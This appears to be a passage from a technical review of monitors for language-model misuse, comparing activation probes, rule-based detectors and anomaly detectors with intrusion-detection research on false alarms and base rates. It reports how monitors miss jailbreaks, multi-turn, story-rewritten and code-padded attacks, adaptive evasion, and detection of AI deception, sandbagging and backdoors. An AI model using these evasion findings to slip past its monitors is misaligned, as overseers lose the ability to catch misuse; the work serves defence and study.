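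Changes other than length also caused trouble. The chosen probe missed 26% of attacks that developed over several turns of a conversation, even though its training data included such attacks. It missed 42% of attacks that another Gemini model had rewritten as part of a story. Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked to classify the text of the same prompts, missed 14% of the multi-turn attacks and 21% of the story attacks. But the probe did better on a set of existing jailbreaks, missing 2.4% while Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 8.7%. Neither method was best on every kind of input, so a single test set could have made either one look superior.

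A single overall score can also mislead. Kramár and colleagues ranked the methods by a weighted error that counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as much as a missed attack, which is sensible if attacks are rare. The standard attention probe had a weighted error of 3.5%, slightly better than the 3.7% of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model reading the text. But the probe missed 88% of the long attacks, compared with 55% for Flash Lite. An attacker who knew this could often avoid detection by pasting a request into a large amount of code.

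The study also shows how easily a search for the best detector picks a lucky one. The team trained each design from 100 random starting points and kept the version that did best on a separate validation set. Another version often did much better on the test set, so a less careful team could have reported that one instead. An automated search through about 2,500 designs had a similar problem. Kramár and colleagues think a large early improvement came from chance, and the final designs gained less on the test set than they had during the search.

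Google has since put probes for cyberattack requests into production, based on the study's findings. The best results came from combining methods. When Gemini 2.5 Flash checked the 8% of prompts whose probe scores were least certain, the overall error was lower than for either method alone, although the margins of error were wide. The published tests cover only user input, and their main results concern only cyberattacks.

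### Real traffic without real failures

The owner of a language model can avoid some of the difficulties that Lincoln Laboratory faced. The harmless examples in the Gemini study included real coding and chat traffic from which Google had removed personal information. Kramár and colleagues trained on traffic from one Google product and tested on traffic from another, which is a much better check on false alarms than a simulation. Outside researchers usually can't use customers' conversations this way because of privacy.

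A model's owner can also replay a case if they have saved the text and the exact version of the model. Running the text through the model again reproduces the activations, apart from tiny rounding differences, so the owner can compare a new monitor with an old one on last month's traffic. The owner can also change one name in a prompt and measure how much the monitor's score changes. On a computer network, by contrast, an attack's effect depends on the state of many machines, and Lincoln Laboratory needed between a week and a month to develop each attack.

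Replaying a case requires knowing which version of the model produced it. Evertz and colleagues found that more than 20% of the papers they reviewed didn't identify their model precisely enough. One product name can cover several versions, and a version stored at lower numerical precision can behave differently.

Researchers have no agreed sample of real failures for testing monitors. GAVEL's tests used synthetic scams and hate speech, Johnston and colleagues used faulty arithmetic and similar tasks, and Google used attack requests that its own security experts had collected. If one monitor detects 95% of cases in one of these sets and another detects 80% in a different set, those rates don't show which monitor is better. The DARPA evaluations had flaws, but they gave every group the same attacks.

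With enough real traffic, a monitor's owner can estimate how often it will raise a false alarm. Estimating how many real failures it will catch requires examples of those failures. For the most worrying kinds, such as a model that deceives its users for its own ends, researchers created almost all the available examples.

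## False alarms when bad cases are rare

Knowing a monitor's false positive rate on real traffic isn't enough to predict how many of its alerts will be real. Axelsson showed in 2000 that when attacks are very rare, a detector's false positive rate matters far more than the share of attacks it catches.

Axelsson introduced the problem with a medical test that is right for 99% of people with a disease and 99% of people without it. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, then among a million people, 99 of the 100 who are ill test positive, but so do 9,999 of the 999,900 who are healthy. Someone who tests positive therefore has only about a 1% chance of being ill. People usually guess a much higher figure because they overlook how rare the disease is, a mistake called the base-rate fallacy.

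### Axelsson's calculation

Bayes' theorem turns the same reasoning into a formula:

precision = (p × TPR) / [p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR]

Here p is the base rate, TPR is the true positive rate and FPR is the false positive rate. The numerator is the share of all cases that are bad and raise an alert. The denominator adds the share that are harmless and raise an alert.

Axelsson imagined a site with a few tens of workstations, a couple of dozen users and one security officer, who probably had other duties. Such a site could produce a million audit records a day. He assumed two attempted intrusions a day, each leaving ten records, a figure based on an earlier study of intrusion traces in system logs. The base rate of intrusion records is then 20 in a million.

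Suppose a detector catches every intrusion and has a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000. The formula gives

precision = 0.00002 / (0.00002 + 0.99998 × 0.00001) ≈ 2/3

which Axelsson reports as 66%. If the detector catches only 70% of intrusions, precision falls to 58%. So missing almost a third of the attacks lowers precision by only eight points. But if the false positive rate rises to 1 in 1,000, precision drops to about 2%, even with perfect detection.

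The same formula is easier to use when written as odds:

odds that an alert is real = odds that any case is bad × (TPR / FPR)

In Axelsson's example, the odds that a record belongs to an intrusion are about 1 to 50,000. If a detector catches every intrusion and has a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000, an alert multiplies those odds by 100,000, to about 2 to 1. For half of the alerts to be real at this base rate, a detector has to be about 50,000 times as likely to flag a bad case as a harmless one.

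Axelsson called his inputs subjective and wanted researchers to measure them. He doubted the false alarm problem would ease, because faster computers would produce more audit data while intrusions probably wouldn't increase as quickly.

### Which detectors came close

Axelsson then compared published test results with his target of catching 70% of intrusions with a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000. The two anomaly detectors for which he had results, and two signature systems from the 1998 DARPA evaluation, all had false positive rates at least ten times his target. At the highest of these rates, only about one alert in 1,000 would be real.

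Three systems came close to the target: the best performer in the DARPA evaluation, a system the evaluators did not name; RIPPER, a program that learns rules from data; and a hidden Markov model, a statistical model of sequences. Axelsson concluded that anomaly detection might have a long way to go and that the picture for signatures was less clear. He had been less favourable to signatures a year earlier, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (1999), where he doubted that even detectors with a predefined policy could reach such a low false-alarm rate while still catching half of the attacks.

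The comparison is weak evidence against anomaly detection in general. Both anomaly detectors came from one 1993 study and used simple statistics about each user's behaviour. RIPPER and the hidden Markov model were trained partly on normal system calls, the requests that programs make to the operating system, so neither was a signature system in the sense that Snort is. Axelsson also suspected that the DARPA results made the systems look better than they were. The evaluators had varied the attacks between training and testing, but he thought they had not varied the background traffic, so the systems would have encountered little new harmless activity.

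### How many Snort alerts are false

Field studies of Snort show that signature systems can also overwhelm their operators with false alarms. Vaarandi and Guerra-Manzanares report in *Stream Clustering Guided Supervised Learning for Classifying NIDS Alerts* that an organisation's network detectors can raise tens or hundreds of thousands of alerts a day.

Three figures for the share of false alerts often appear together, but they are not equally good evidence. The lowest, 96%, comes from *Investigating the problem of IDS false alarms* (2008), in which Tjhai, Papadaki and colleagues ran Snort on a university's web server. In a companion experiment, *The problem of false alarms* (2008), 69% of Snort's alerts on the simulated DARPA traffic from 1999 were false. Lincoln Laboratory had included a large number of attacks in that traffic, which probably explains part of the difference.

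*A test of intrusion alert filtering based on network information* (Sommestad and Franke, 2015) reports that more than 98% of Snort's alerts during a cyber security exercise were false alarms. Attackers are present in such an exercise, so a lack of attacks can't fully explain the false alarms.

The 99% figure is the weakest of the three. In *Empirical Analysis and Validation of Security Alerts Filtering Techniques*, Cotroneo, Paudice and Pecchia refer to analyses in which 99% of alerts were false. Their study compares ways of filtering 14 months of alerts from a cloud service, so the figure isn't their own count of Snort alerts.

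In *On the Detection Capabilities of Signature-Based Intrusion Detection Systems* (2022), Díaz-Verdejo, Muñoz-Calle and colleagues applied Snort's web rules to 14.15 million requests that a library service at the University of Seville received in one month. They reviewed the alerts by hand and counted an alert as false if the request was not an attack.

| Snort rules switched on | Alerts | Real | Precision | Known attacks caught in separate tests |
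|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended default | 57 | 57 | 100% | 8% |
| All except those marked as deleted | 85,641 | 1,356 | 1.6% | 79% |
| All | 91,791 | 1,356 | 1.5% | 83% |

With every rule on, 98.5% of the alerts were false, although the rules flagged only about 0.6% of harmless requests. The default rules raised no false alarms, but they missed nearly all the attacks in separate tests, which averaged results over seven collections of known attacks. Operators therefore trade false alarms against missed attacks when they switch rules on and off, just as they do when they set a probe's threshold.

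False alarms from rules can be easy to trace. With the middle setting, three of the 3,198 rules produced 96% of the alerts. The most frequent alert came from a rule that matched any request for robots.txt, a file that search engines routinely fetch to learn which pages to skip. In about 16 hours of work, Díaz-Verdejo and colleagues found and switched off the rules responsible for all the false alarms, without losing any of the 1,356 real alerts. They measured this on the same traffic they had used to choose the rules, so the result on a new month would probably be worse. Still, an operator with a single anomaly score has no individual rule to switch off, and raising the threshold reduces detection of everything.

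"False" can also mean several things. For *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) surveyed 20 people who work in security operations centres and interviewed 21. The study was mainly based on interviews, so the 99% in its title is not a measurement. The analysts distinguished false alarms, where no security event had occurred, from "benign triggers", where the alert was correct but had a legitimate explanation. For example, a rule might correctly detect an outdated version of Java on a machine that the organisation has decided not to update. The analysts attributed most of their false positives to benign triggers. Some researchers use another category for real attacks that cannot succeed, such as an attempt to exploit a Windows flaw on a Linux server.

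When GAVEL's phishing rule fires on a charity newsletter, the alert is a benign trigger, and a better classifier would not remove it. If the classifier wrongly detects a threat in a recipe, that is a classifier error. An operator who counts both together as false positives can't tell whether to rewrite the rule or retrain the classifier.

### A provider with a million conversations a day

Axelsson's calculation also applies to monitoring a language model. Suppose a provider handles a million conversations a day, 20 of them bad, and its monitor catches 95% of the bad ones. The monitor then raises 19 correct alerts a day.

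If the monitor's false positive rate is 0.4%, which is about GAVEL's average over its nine misuse categories, it also raises about 4,000 false alarms. Only 19 of its 4,019 alerts are then real, a precision of just under 0.5%. At 8.8%, GAVEL's rate on ordinary chatbot conversations, it raises about 88,000 false alarms, and about one alert in 4,600 is real. For half the alerts to be real, the false positive rate would have to be about 2 in 100,000.

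This problem doesn't show up in overall accuracy. The monitor with a false positive rate of 0.4% classifies 99.6% of conversations correctly, but a monitor that never raised an alert would classify about 99.998% correctly.

The figure of 20 bad conversations is an assumption, and a realistic number depends on what the provider counts as bad. Requests for help with spam are presumably far more common than attempts to make a biological weapon. The next table repeats the calculation for other base rates, still assuming 95% detection.

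| Bad conversations per million | Precision, FPR 0.4% | Precision, FPR 8.8% | FPR at which half the alerts are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.05% | 0.002% | 0.0002% |
| 20 | 0.5% | 0.02% | 0.002% |
| 200 | 4.5% | 0.2% | 0.02% |
| 2,000 | 32% | 2.1% | 0.2% |
| 20,000 | 83% | 18% | 1.9% |

Real and simulated computer networks provide base rates for comparison. Ulvila and Gaffney (2003), in *Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems*, report 43 attempted intrusions in 660,000 sessions, or about 65 per million, for one day of the 1998 DARPA evaluation. In the Seville traffic, three detection programs together found 2,266 attacks, or 160 per million requests, and they may have missed others. A monitor with a false positive rate of 0.4% would have a precision of 1.5% if harmful conversations were as common as the DARPA intrusions, and 3.7% if they were as common as the attacks found in the Seville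 traffic.

The formula does not depend on how a monitor works, so a rule and an anomaly score with the same two error rates would have the same precision on the same traffic. In practice they often detect different things, which changes the base rate. If the 20 bad conversations were spread over nine kinds of misuse, each of GAVEL's rules would have only about two to detect. An anomaly detector could correctly flag all 20, along with kinds of misuse that nobody had thought of, but harmless novelty of any sort could also trigger it.

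Showing that a monitor meets such a strict target takes a lot of data. If a monitor raises no false alarms on n harmless conversations, the usual 95% upper limit on its false positive rate is about 3/n. To show that the rate is below 2 in 100,000, a provider would need about 150,000 harmless conversations with no alerts. Most published tests of activation monitors use a few hundred or a few thousand, which is enough to reject a bad monitor but too few to show that a monitor's false positive rate is low enough for detecting rare misuse.

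### What AUROC leaves out

AUROC is the average true positive rate over all false positive rates from 0 to 100%. If the provider can tolerate only 2 false alarms per 100,000 harmless conversations, only false positive rates from 0 to 0.002% matter to it. A detector's performance in that range has almost no effect on its AUROC.

AUROC can mislead badly when bad cases are rare, as two imaginary detectors show. Detector A scores 1% of harmless conversations above every bad one and the other 99% below every bad one, so its AUROC is 0.99. Detector B scores 80% of bad conversations above every harmless one and the other 20% at random, so its AUROC is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.90.

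The provider in the example would want detector B, which could catch 16 of the 20 bad conversations with no false alarms. With detector A, the provider would have to accept about 10,000 false alarms a day before catching any bad conversations.

Ulvila and Gaffney reject the area under the ROC curve (AUROC) as a measure of effectiveness because the value of one intrusion detector over another depends on the base rate and on how harmful each kind of mistake is, and AUROC includes neither. AUROC is still useful for checking whether activations contain any signal at all, as in the Alice and Bob experiments.

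### Counting tokens, conversations or users

A false positive rate also needs a unit. Axelsson grouped his million records into 100,000 events of ten records each, with one event per intrusion. A rate of 1 in 100,000 means one false alarm a day if it is measured per event, and ten if it is measured per record. Precision per record is still two-thirds if each of the 20 intrusive records counts as a separate real alert. But if the ten records from each intrusion arrive as a single alert, the security officer sees two real alerts and ten false ones. Axelsson acknowledged that he had "somewhat skirted the issue" by fixing the unit at ten records.

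Activation monitors score every token, so the gap between per-token and per-conversation error rates can be much larger. A million conversations a day, at 1,000 tokens each, contain a billion tokens. A false positive rate of 1 in 100,000 per token, which resembles Axelsson's target, would produce 10,000 false detections a day. If these are scattered independently, they affect about 1% of conversations. Rozenfeld and colleagues measure errors per token for elements and usually per conversation for rules, so the two error rates can't be compared directly.

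Smaller units usually lower the base rate too. If each conversation has 20 messages and each bad conversation contains one bad message, 20 bad conversations in a million become 20 bad messages in 20 million.

Counting alerts by user instead of by conversation can help or hurt. Suppose the million conversations come from 200,000 people who have five each, and four of those people account for all 20 bad ones. If the provider flags anyone with at least one alert, a false positive rate of 0.4% per conversation means flagging about 2% of harmless users per day. Over a month, at 150 conversations per user, it would flag 45% of them at least once if the errors are independent.

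If the provider flags only people with two or more alerts in a day, it flags about 32 harmless users and almost certainly all four bad ones. Precision rises from under 0.5% to 11%, without any change to the monitor. The improvement depends heavily on each user's false alarms being independent, but a crime novelist whose work sets off the monitor once will probably set it off again. The rule would also miss someone who misuses the model only once.

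Grouping cases this way may especially suit some kinds of anomaly detection. Axelsson conceded that his assumption of one event per attack fits a masquerader poorly, because someone using a stolen account may leave traces in many more records. Similarly, someone who tries all week to get harmful help from a language model leaves more evidence than a single conversation contains.

### What an error costs

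Axelsson judged detectors by their precision, and wanted at least half of the alerts to be real because he thought that operators would otherwise stop paying attention. Ulvila and Gaffney instead compare the cost of a mistake in each direction. If C is the cost of failing to respond to an intrusion, measured in false alarms, then responding to an alert is worthwhile when

C × p × TPR > (1 − p) × FPR

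In other words, C must be larger than the number of false alerts per real one.

In one worked example, a missed intrusion is treated as 500 times as bad as a false alarm, and the base rate is the DARPA figure of 65 per million sessions. The best available setting for one detector catches 72% of intrusions with a false positive rate of 15 in 100,000. By Bayes' theorem, only about 24% of its alerts are real intrusions, but responding to every alert is still the best policy because a miss is so much worse than a false alarm. It would be better to ignore all the alerts if intrusions were rarer than about 1 in 15 million, and to treat every session as an intrusion if they were more common than about 7 in 1,000.

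This method assumes that the hundredth false alarm does as much harm as the first and gets the same attention. That is reasonable if a program handles the alarms but doubtful if a person does, which was Axelsson's concern.

The language model provider gets about 210 false alerts for every real one at a false positive rate of 0.4%, and about 4,600 at 8.8%. Whether that is acceptable depends on what happens when an alert is raised.

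If an alert blocks the conversation, every false alarm denies someone a legitimate answer. At a false alarm rate of 8.8%, this would happen in about one in 11 harmless conversations, which few providers could accept for the sake of 19 bad ones. If an alert only starts a second automated check, a false alarm uses a little computing time, and even at 8.8% the provider would run that check on less than a tenth of its traffic.

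Human review takes much more time. In the Seville study, an expert took about a minute and a half to judge each distinct request or pattern of requests. At that speed, reviewing 4,000 alerts a day would take 100 hours of work each day, and reviewing 88,000 would take 2,200 hours, or 275 people working eight-hour shifts. Reading a long conversation would usually take longer than reading a web request.

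The harm from ignoring a real alert varies even more. Annoying 210 customers is probably not worth it to stop one spam message, but it would be well worth it to stop someone from making a weapon. With signature rules, the provider can choose a different threshold and response for each kind of harm. An anomaly score doesn't identify the kind of harm, so the provider has to choose its first response without knowing how much harm ignoring the alert would do.

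## Detecting attacks not seen before

Tests on networks and on language models support weaker versions of two common claims about anomaly detectors and signature rules. The first is that anomaly detectors can catch zero-day attacks, meaning attacks the defender has no prior description of, and this is the usual argument for accepting their false alarms. The second is that signature rules catch only attacks their writers already knew about.

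### Old rules against new attacks

Holm (2014), in *Signature Based Intrusion Detection for Zero-Day Attacks*, tested the previously unvalidated claim that signatures cannot detect zero-day attacks. He ran 356 severe attacks against Snort with an old official rule set. The rule writers could in theory have known about 173 of these attacks, and the other 183 were zero-days.

On average, Snort detected 17% of the zero-days (about 31 attacks) and 54% of the known attacks. Holm also examined how prone the successful rules were to false alarms and how easily attackers could evade them, and then conservatively estimated the zero-day detection rate at 8.2%. The drop in detection from known attacks to zero-days resembles the one in the 1999 DARPA evaluation. But Snort also missed 46% of the known attacks, which its rules could have covered, so many of its failures were not due to novelty.

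A rule can catch a new attack if it describes something that many attacks share. The PHF rule matches any request for the flawed script, whatever command the attacker sends with it, so it also covers exploits written after the rule. Other rules describe a type of payload, such as the long run of "do nothing" instructions that attackers often place before their code. Joel Esler (2013), in *Re: Zero day attack protection*, a message to Snort's mailing list, wrote that his rule-writing team quite often found that an existing rule already covered a new vulnerability. They called this "prior coverage" and added a reference to the old rule.

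Snort's manual recommends writing rules that target vulnerabilities rather than specific exploits. *Analyzing Root Causes of Intrusion Detection False-Negatives* (Ficke, Schweitzer and colleagues, 2019) describes a rule that doesn't follow this advice because it looks for the string "1=1", which is common in SQL injection but not essential to it. In the paper's test data, Snort raised alerts on only 4 of 62 instances of SQL injection, and those alerts were for unusually small packets, not the injection. Snort also missed an attack on the Windows flaw MS08-067, although it had several rules for that flaw. Suricata caught the attack with its default rules. A "known" attack is therefore one that somebody could have written a good rule for, even if a given rule set doesn't include one.

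Cisco, which owns Snort, now uses machine learning for part of this problem. Its *Detecting Zero-days with SnortML White Paper* (2024) acknowledges that signatures may miss previously unknown variants of known vulnerabilities. SnortML is meant to catch these variants. It is a trained classifier, so it is closer to a probe than to an anomaly detector.

### The closed-world argument

Sommer and Paxson argued in *Outside the Closed World* that machine learning is much better at finding things that resemble what it has already seen than at finding things that don't belong, which is a reason to expect this division of labour. For example, an online shop's recommendation system looks for products that the same customers tend to buy, and has no need to find products that go with nothing else.

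A spam filter is trained on both spam and ordinary email, so it only has to find a boundary between the two. A crude model of each is enough if most messages fall on the right side. A detector trained only on normal activity has no examples of attacks, so it has to assume that anything unlike its training examples is an attack. This is called the closed-world assumption. It is safe only if the examples cover practically everything normal, and on a real network they don't.

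The provider in the previous section needed a false positive rate of about 0.002%, so its model of normal would have to be complete enough to accept about 99.998% of harmless conversations. A model that accepted 99% would flag about 10,000 harmless conversations a day.

Sommer and Paxson concluded that machine learning may be better suited to finding variations of known attacks than to finding unknown ones. SnortML fits that conclusion well.

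Rimmer, Nadeem and colleagues (2022), in *Open-World Network Intrusion Detection*, argue for anomaly detection because attacks keep changing and defenders need at least one method that doesn't assume complete knowledge of them. A new attack may also have familiar consequences. For example, an intruder who gets in through an unknown flaw still has to send the stolen data out, which may be easy to see in outbound traffic.

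The closed-world objection thus applies to both anomaly detection and signature rules. Nobody can list everything harmless or every attack, and anyone who trains a classifier only on known attacks implicitly assumes that list is complete. Which gap matters more depends on the data. Sommer and Paxson were writing about network traffic, and a language model's activations might be easier to work with because the model has already learned to represent new topics in terms of familiar ones.

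Some results from vision-language models, which take images as well as text, support this. *Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) presents LoD, a detector that uses no attack-specific data. Its average AUROC was between 0.97 and 0.98 on three models, higher than every other method compared. LoD computes its anomaly score with an autoencoder (a network that learns to reconstruct its input) trained only on safe prompts.

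*Learning to Detect Unseen Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports two further experiments on the same detector. Harmless prompts on topics far from the training data scored about the same as ordinary harmless prompts, and well below the attacks, so a model of normal inputs can sometimes score new topics as normal. Adding unsafe examples to the training data brought no consistent improvement. On all three models, it improved detection of one attack and worsened detection of another. Both results come from AUROC or average scores, though, which can't show whether the detector would meet a target like 0.002%.

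### Three ways an attack can be new

An attack on a language model can be new in at least three ways. Someone may ask for a familiar kind of harm in an unfamiliar form, such as a new jailbreak. The harm itself may be new, such as a type of scam that the monitor's builder never considered. Or the model may produce its output through an unfamiliar internal mechanism, such as a backdoor, even if the output looks ordinary. The chance of detecting an attack depends on which of these is new and on the kind of monitor.

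| | Signature rule | Probe | Model of normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known harm, new form | Fires if the new form keeps the features that the rule matches | Often works if the training examples were varied | Works if the new form disturbs the activations |
| New harm | Fires only if the harm happens to satisfy an existing rule | Unreliable, even for a close relative of a known harm | May work, but may also flag harmless new topics |
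| New internal mechanism | Fires only if the output is a known harm | Much the same, unless it learned from a similar mechanism | Has the best chance, if the trusted set doesn't contain the mechanism |

### A known harm in a new form

Rules over activations work well despite some changes of form. GAVEL's rules, for example, kept working in Spanish and Mandarin because translation changes the words but not the elements. The evidence on probes is more mixed, and their results depend largely on how varied their training examples were.

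Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes on seven language models, each time with one collection of harmful requests and one of harmless requests. On new examples from the same collections, the probes were more than 98% accurate. On AdvBench and HarmBench, two other collections of harmful requests, they caught between 0% and 43% of the requests. They also flagged between 5% and 21% of the harmless requests in Dolly, another new collection. In five of the 14 combinations of model and training data, the probe flagged Dolly's harmless requests more often than the harmful requests in either AdvBench or HarmBench.

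Wang and colleagues tested what the probes had learned by having GPT-4o replace the harmful parts of requests but keep the sentence structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless requests. When GPT-4o also changed the phrasing, the probes classified 83% to 100% correctly. They had mostly learned how harmful requests in their training data were phrased. They had also learned to associate certain words with harm, since they flagged 40% to 80% of harmless questions such as "How to kill a Python process".

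This probably explains the failures on AdvBench too. One of the harmful training sets, ForbiddenQuestions, consists of questions, while the harmless training set is mostly instructions. AdvBench's harmful requests are also mostly instructions, so their form is closer to that of the harmless examples.

Probes detect many more unseen attacks when their training data is more varied. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, combined 18 datasets with 105,000 prompts, including jailbreaks, plain harmful requests and prompt injections (instructions hidden in material the model reads, such as an email). He trained a probe on all but one dataset, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for each dataset. On Llama 3.1 8B, his probe caught 91% of AdvBench prompts, where Wang and colleagues' probes for the same model caught 15% and 42%. It caught 43% of HarmBench prompts, where theirs caught 8%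 and 29%.

The probe performed considerably worse on datasets left out of its training. Its AUROC was 0.996 with ordinary cross-validation, in which the training and test examples come from the same datasets, but 0.912 when the test dataset was new. On three other models, the AUROC fell from 0.998 or more to between 0.829 and 0.920.

| Kind of attack, always from a dataset left out of training | Share caught |
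|---|---|
| Attacks on agents through their tools | 99% |
| Attempts to extract hidden information | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | 71% |
| Plain harmful requests | 70% |
| Injections hidden in other material | 67% |

The false positive rate in this test was 6.8%, but it varied from 0.4% on Dolly to 17% on a collection of Enron emails. Results also varied between models. The probe caught 99% of one set of attacks on agents when it ran on Llama, but none of them on a small Qwen model.

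Part of the trouble is that datasets are easy to tell apart. Another classifier, given the same activations, identified a prompt's dataset 89% of the time. Eleven of the datasets were entirely harmful or entirely harmless, so a probe could do well in training by recognising the dataset. Fomin tried seven standard remedies, and the best raised average accuracy by 0.7 points. A probe on an early layer in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) had a similar weakness. It separated two harmless collections from each other (AUROC 0.866) better than it separated harmful prompts from harmless ones (0.643).

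A new dataset may not contain new types of attack, so Fomin's results could overstate how well detection works on them. Tests that withhold a whole type of attack from training can also be easy. In *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026), a detector called AdvGuard caught 99.98% of attacks from families left out of its training, with no false alarms. But all four families aimed to make a model reveal its operator's hidden instructions, so a withheld family may have looked much like the other three.

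Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*, measured how much such resemblance matters. Their detector models known jailbreaks instead of normal use, and looks for a series of attack prompts that no known jailbreak explains. For each prompt and each known jailbreak, it computes p, roughly the share of that jailbreak's reference prompts whose activations lie at least as far from the jailbreak's average. It then averages

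−log p

over the last ten prompts. If the prompts really come from that jailbreak, the average is about 1. If each of them lies farther out than 95% of the reference prompts, the average is about 3 or more. The detector raises an alarm when the average stays above a threshold for every known jailbreak, three prompts in a row.

The team withheld each of 11 jailbreak methods in turn on four language models. Halfway through each series of 1,000 prompts, the attacker switched from a known method to the withheld one. The detector flagged the switch in 46% of the series, and a version that used the whole history flagged it in 65%. Neither raised a false alarm in 1,835 series that used a single known method.

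Detection depended almost entirely on how far the new method was from the nearest known one, with a correlation of 0.98 between distance and detection rate across the 11 methods. A jailbreak that closely resembles an old one is hard to recognise as new, though a probe trained on the old one may well catch it anyway. The detector is also designed on the assumption that every prompt is an attack, so it can't distinguish a new jailbreak from a harmless new topic.

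Models of normal activity have had mixed results on jailbreaks. Min, Pham and Sun (2026), in *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models*, built a detector called LCF from only 200 harmless examples. It measures how much the activation of the prompt's last token changes from each layer to the next, and scores each layer by comparing its change with the usual change there. A Mahalanobis distance then combines the layer scores into a single number before the model writes anything.

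On four models, LCF flagged 92% to 100% of jailbreaks that use a role-play template called DAN, 62% to 100% of those that use milder role-play, and 66% to 99% of those that use GCG's optimised strings. A supervised detector trained on labelled examples of each attack did better, and was nearly perfect on three of the four models. LCF's average AUC was 0.16 lower than the supervised detector's on Llama 3, but only 0.03 lower on the largest model, Qwen2.5-14B.

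LCF's results on prompt injection show how much an anomaly detector depends on context. LCF flagged every piece of malicious code hidden in an email, where code is out of place. When the same kind of code appeared in a programming question, LCF flagged 43% on Llama 3, around 90% on two other models and 100% on Qwen2.5-14B.

Results for a single detector can also vary a lot. In *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (MTK), replacing one standard outlier detector with another changed MTK's average score on three jailbreaks from 0.814 to 0.938. The same paper reports that MTK caught 95% of jailbreaks on Llama 2, but when Qian and colleagues replayed 1,729 successful jailbreaks of that model, MTK stopped only 40% on average. The two tests aren't directly comparable, because they used different mixtures of attacks and the second left out failed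 jailbreaks. But the 40% figure is probably closer to what an operator cares about.

*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) reports the best recent result for a probe on a large model. A probe on Beam, a 501-billion-parameter model, detected 93% of harmful passages in records of agents' work that weren't in its training data, with its threshold set to flag at most 5% of difficult harmless records. In a replay of attacks that the security company Gray Swan had adapted to Beam, the probe cut the estimated success rate from 8.3% to 0.6%. The records were new to the probe, but the types of misuse in them may not have been, and the replayed attacks couldn't be adjusted to evade it. Deliberate evasion can reduce detection far more than novelty alone. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, a probe blocked 89 of 100 plain harmful requests but none of 300 that an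 adaptive attack had modified.

### A new harm

It can be hard to tell a new harm from a variant of a known one. The word "deception", for example, covers lying under pressure, hiding information and deliberately doing badly on a test. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) asked whether a probe trained on one kind of deception can detect the others.

The team trained its standard probe on pairs of prompts that told Gemma 2 9B to pretend to be either honest or deceptive. The model's reply to both prompts was the same factual statement, cut off before it could turn out true or false, so the probe had to pick up the instruction to deceive instead of the content of a lie. The team then tested the probe on ten datasets of the model's own honest and deceptive answers.

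The probe's average AUROC was 0.689. It reached 0.984 on a game in which the model had explicit instructions to lie. On a set of questions that pressured the model to deny facts it knew, it scored 0.374, so it tended to give honest answers higher deception scores than lies. On deliberate underperformance it scored 0.518, barely better than guessing.

Natarajan and colleagues then wrote 57 other pairs of prompts, some aimed at particular types of deception such as bluffing or concealment. The best all-round probe averaged 0.721. Choosing the best type-specific probe for each dataset raised the average to 0.797, but that choice required knowing the right answers, which an operator facing an unfamiliar type of deception wouldn't have.

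The activations did contain the necessary information. A probe trained on examples from the test dataset itself reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) similarly found that in Llama 3.1 8B, the 100 directions in which activations varied most on one deception dataset held enough information to separate honest from deceptive answers on every other dataset in the study. So the probes fail largely because they learn the wrong direction, and the right one is hard to identify without examples of the new deception.

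Probes can still detect lies when the language or setting changes. *Rift* (2026) reports that a probe trained only on English lies detected lies in Russian, Chinese, Spanish and German with an AUC of 1.000. The probes also transferred between lies told in role-play and lies told in a bluffing game. Translation doesn't change the kind of lie, and role-play and bluffing both involve a request to deceive, so these results are consistent with the failures above, where the reason for the deception changed.

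A hand-written rule is even less likely to detect a new harm, unless the rule is very broad. GAVEL needed four additional elements before it could detect covert medical promotion.

In principle, an anomaly detector can catch new attacks because it models only normal activity and needs no description of any attack. Min and colleagues tested LCF on 100 plain harmful requests without jailbreaks. The share it flagged ranged from 27% on Llama 3 to 92% on Qwen2.5-14B, and they suggest that the larger model distinguishes harmful content even when no jailbreak is present. That would be encouraging, because the detector had been given no description of these harms. But the requests may also have differed from the 200 calibration examples in topic and style. Testing harmless requests on equally unusual topics would show how much of the 92% is due to harmful content.

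### A new internal mechanism

A backdoor may cause no harm that a rule or probe would detect. One of the two backdoors that Min and colleagues planted made the model refuse ordinary requests. Models often refuse requests, so a rule that fired on every refusal would be useless. The problem is the reason for the refusal, which a description of known harms doesn't include. A probe trained on one backdoor might detect another that works in a similar way, but the probes for "sleeper agents" worked poorly even on the Alice and Bob models.

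Models of normal have their clearest advantage in detecting attacks not seen before. Min and colleagues tested all 56 combinations of the two backdoors, seven kinds of trigger and four language models. Some triggers were fixed words, and others were a style of writing or a type of sentence. On Gemma 2 and the smaller Qwen model, LCF missed fewer than 1% of triggered prompts on average, without being given examples of triggers or backdoored outputs beforehand. Functional attribution, the method based on small changes to the weights, also did very well on backdoors, but it takes far more computing time.

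The averages were 4.2% on Llama 3 and 1.3% on Qwen2.5-14B, excluding one especially poor case on each model. Some preliminary evidence also suggests that different attacks show up in different layers. Jailbreaks caused the largest disturbances in early layers, prompt injections in middle layers and backdoors mostly in the second half of the network. A detector that reads only one layer could therefore miss an attack that a detector reading all layers would find.

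This coverage comes with false alarms. LCF's average false positive rate in the backdoor tests was between 12.5% and 15.7%, depending on the model. At these rates, it would flag at least 125,000 out of a million harmless conversations a day.

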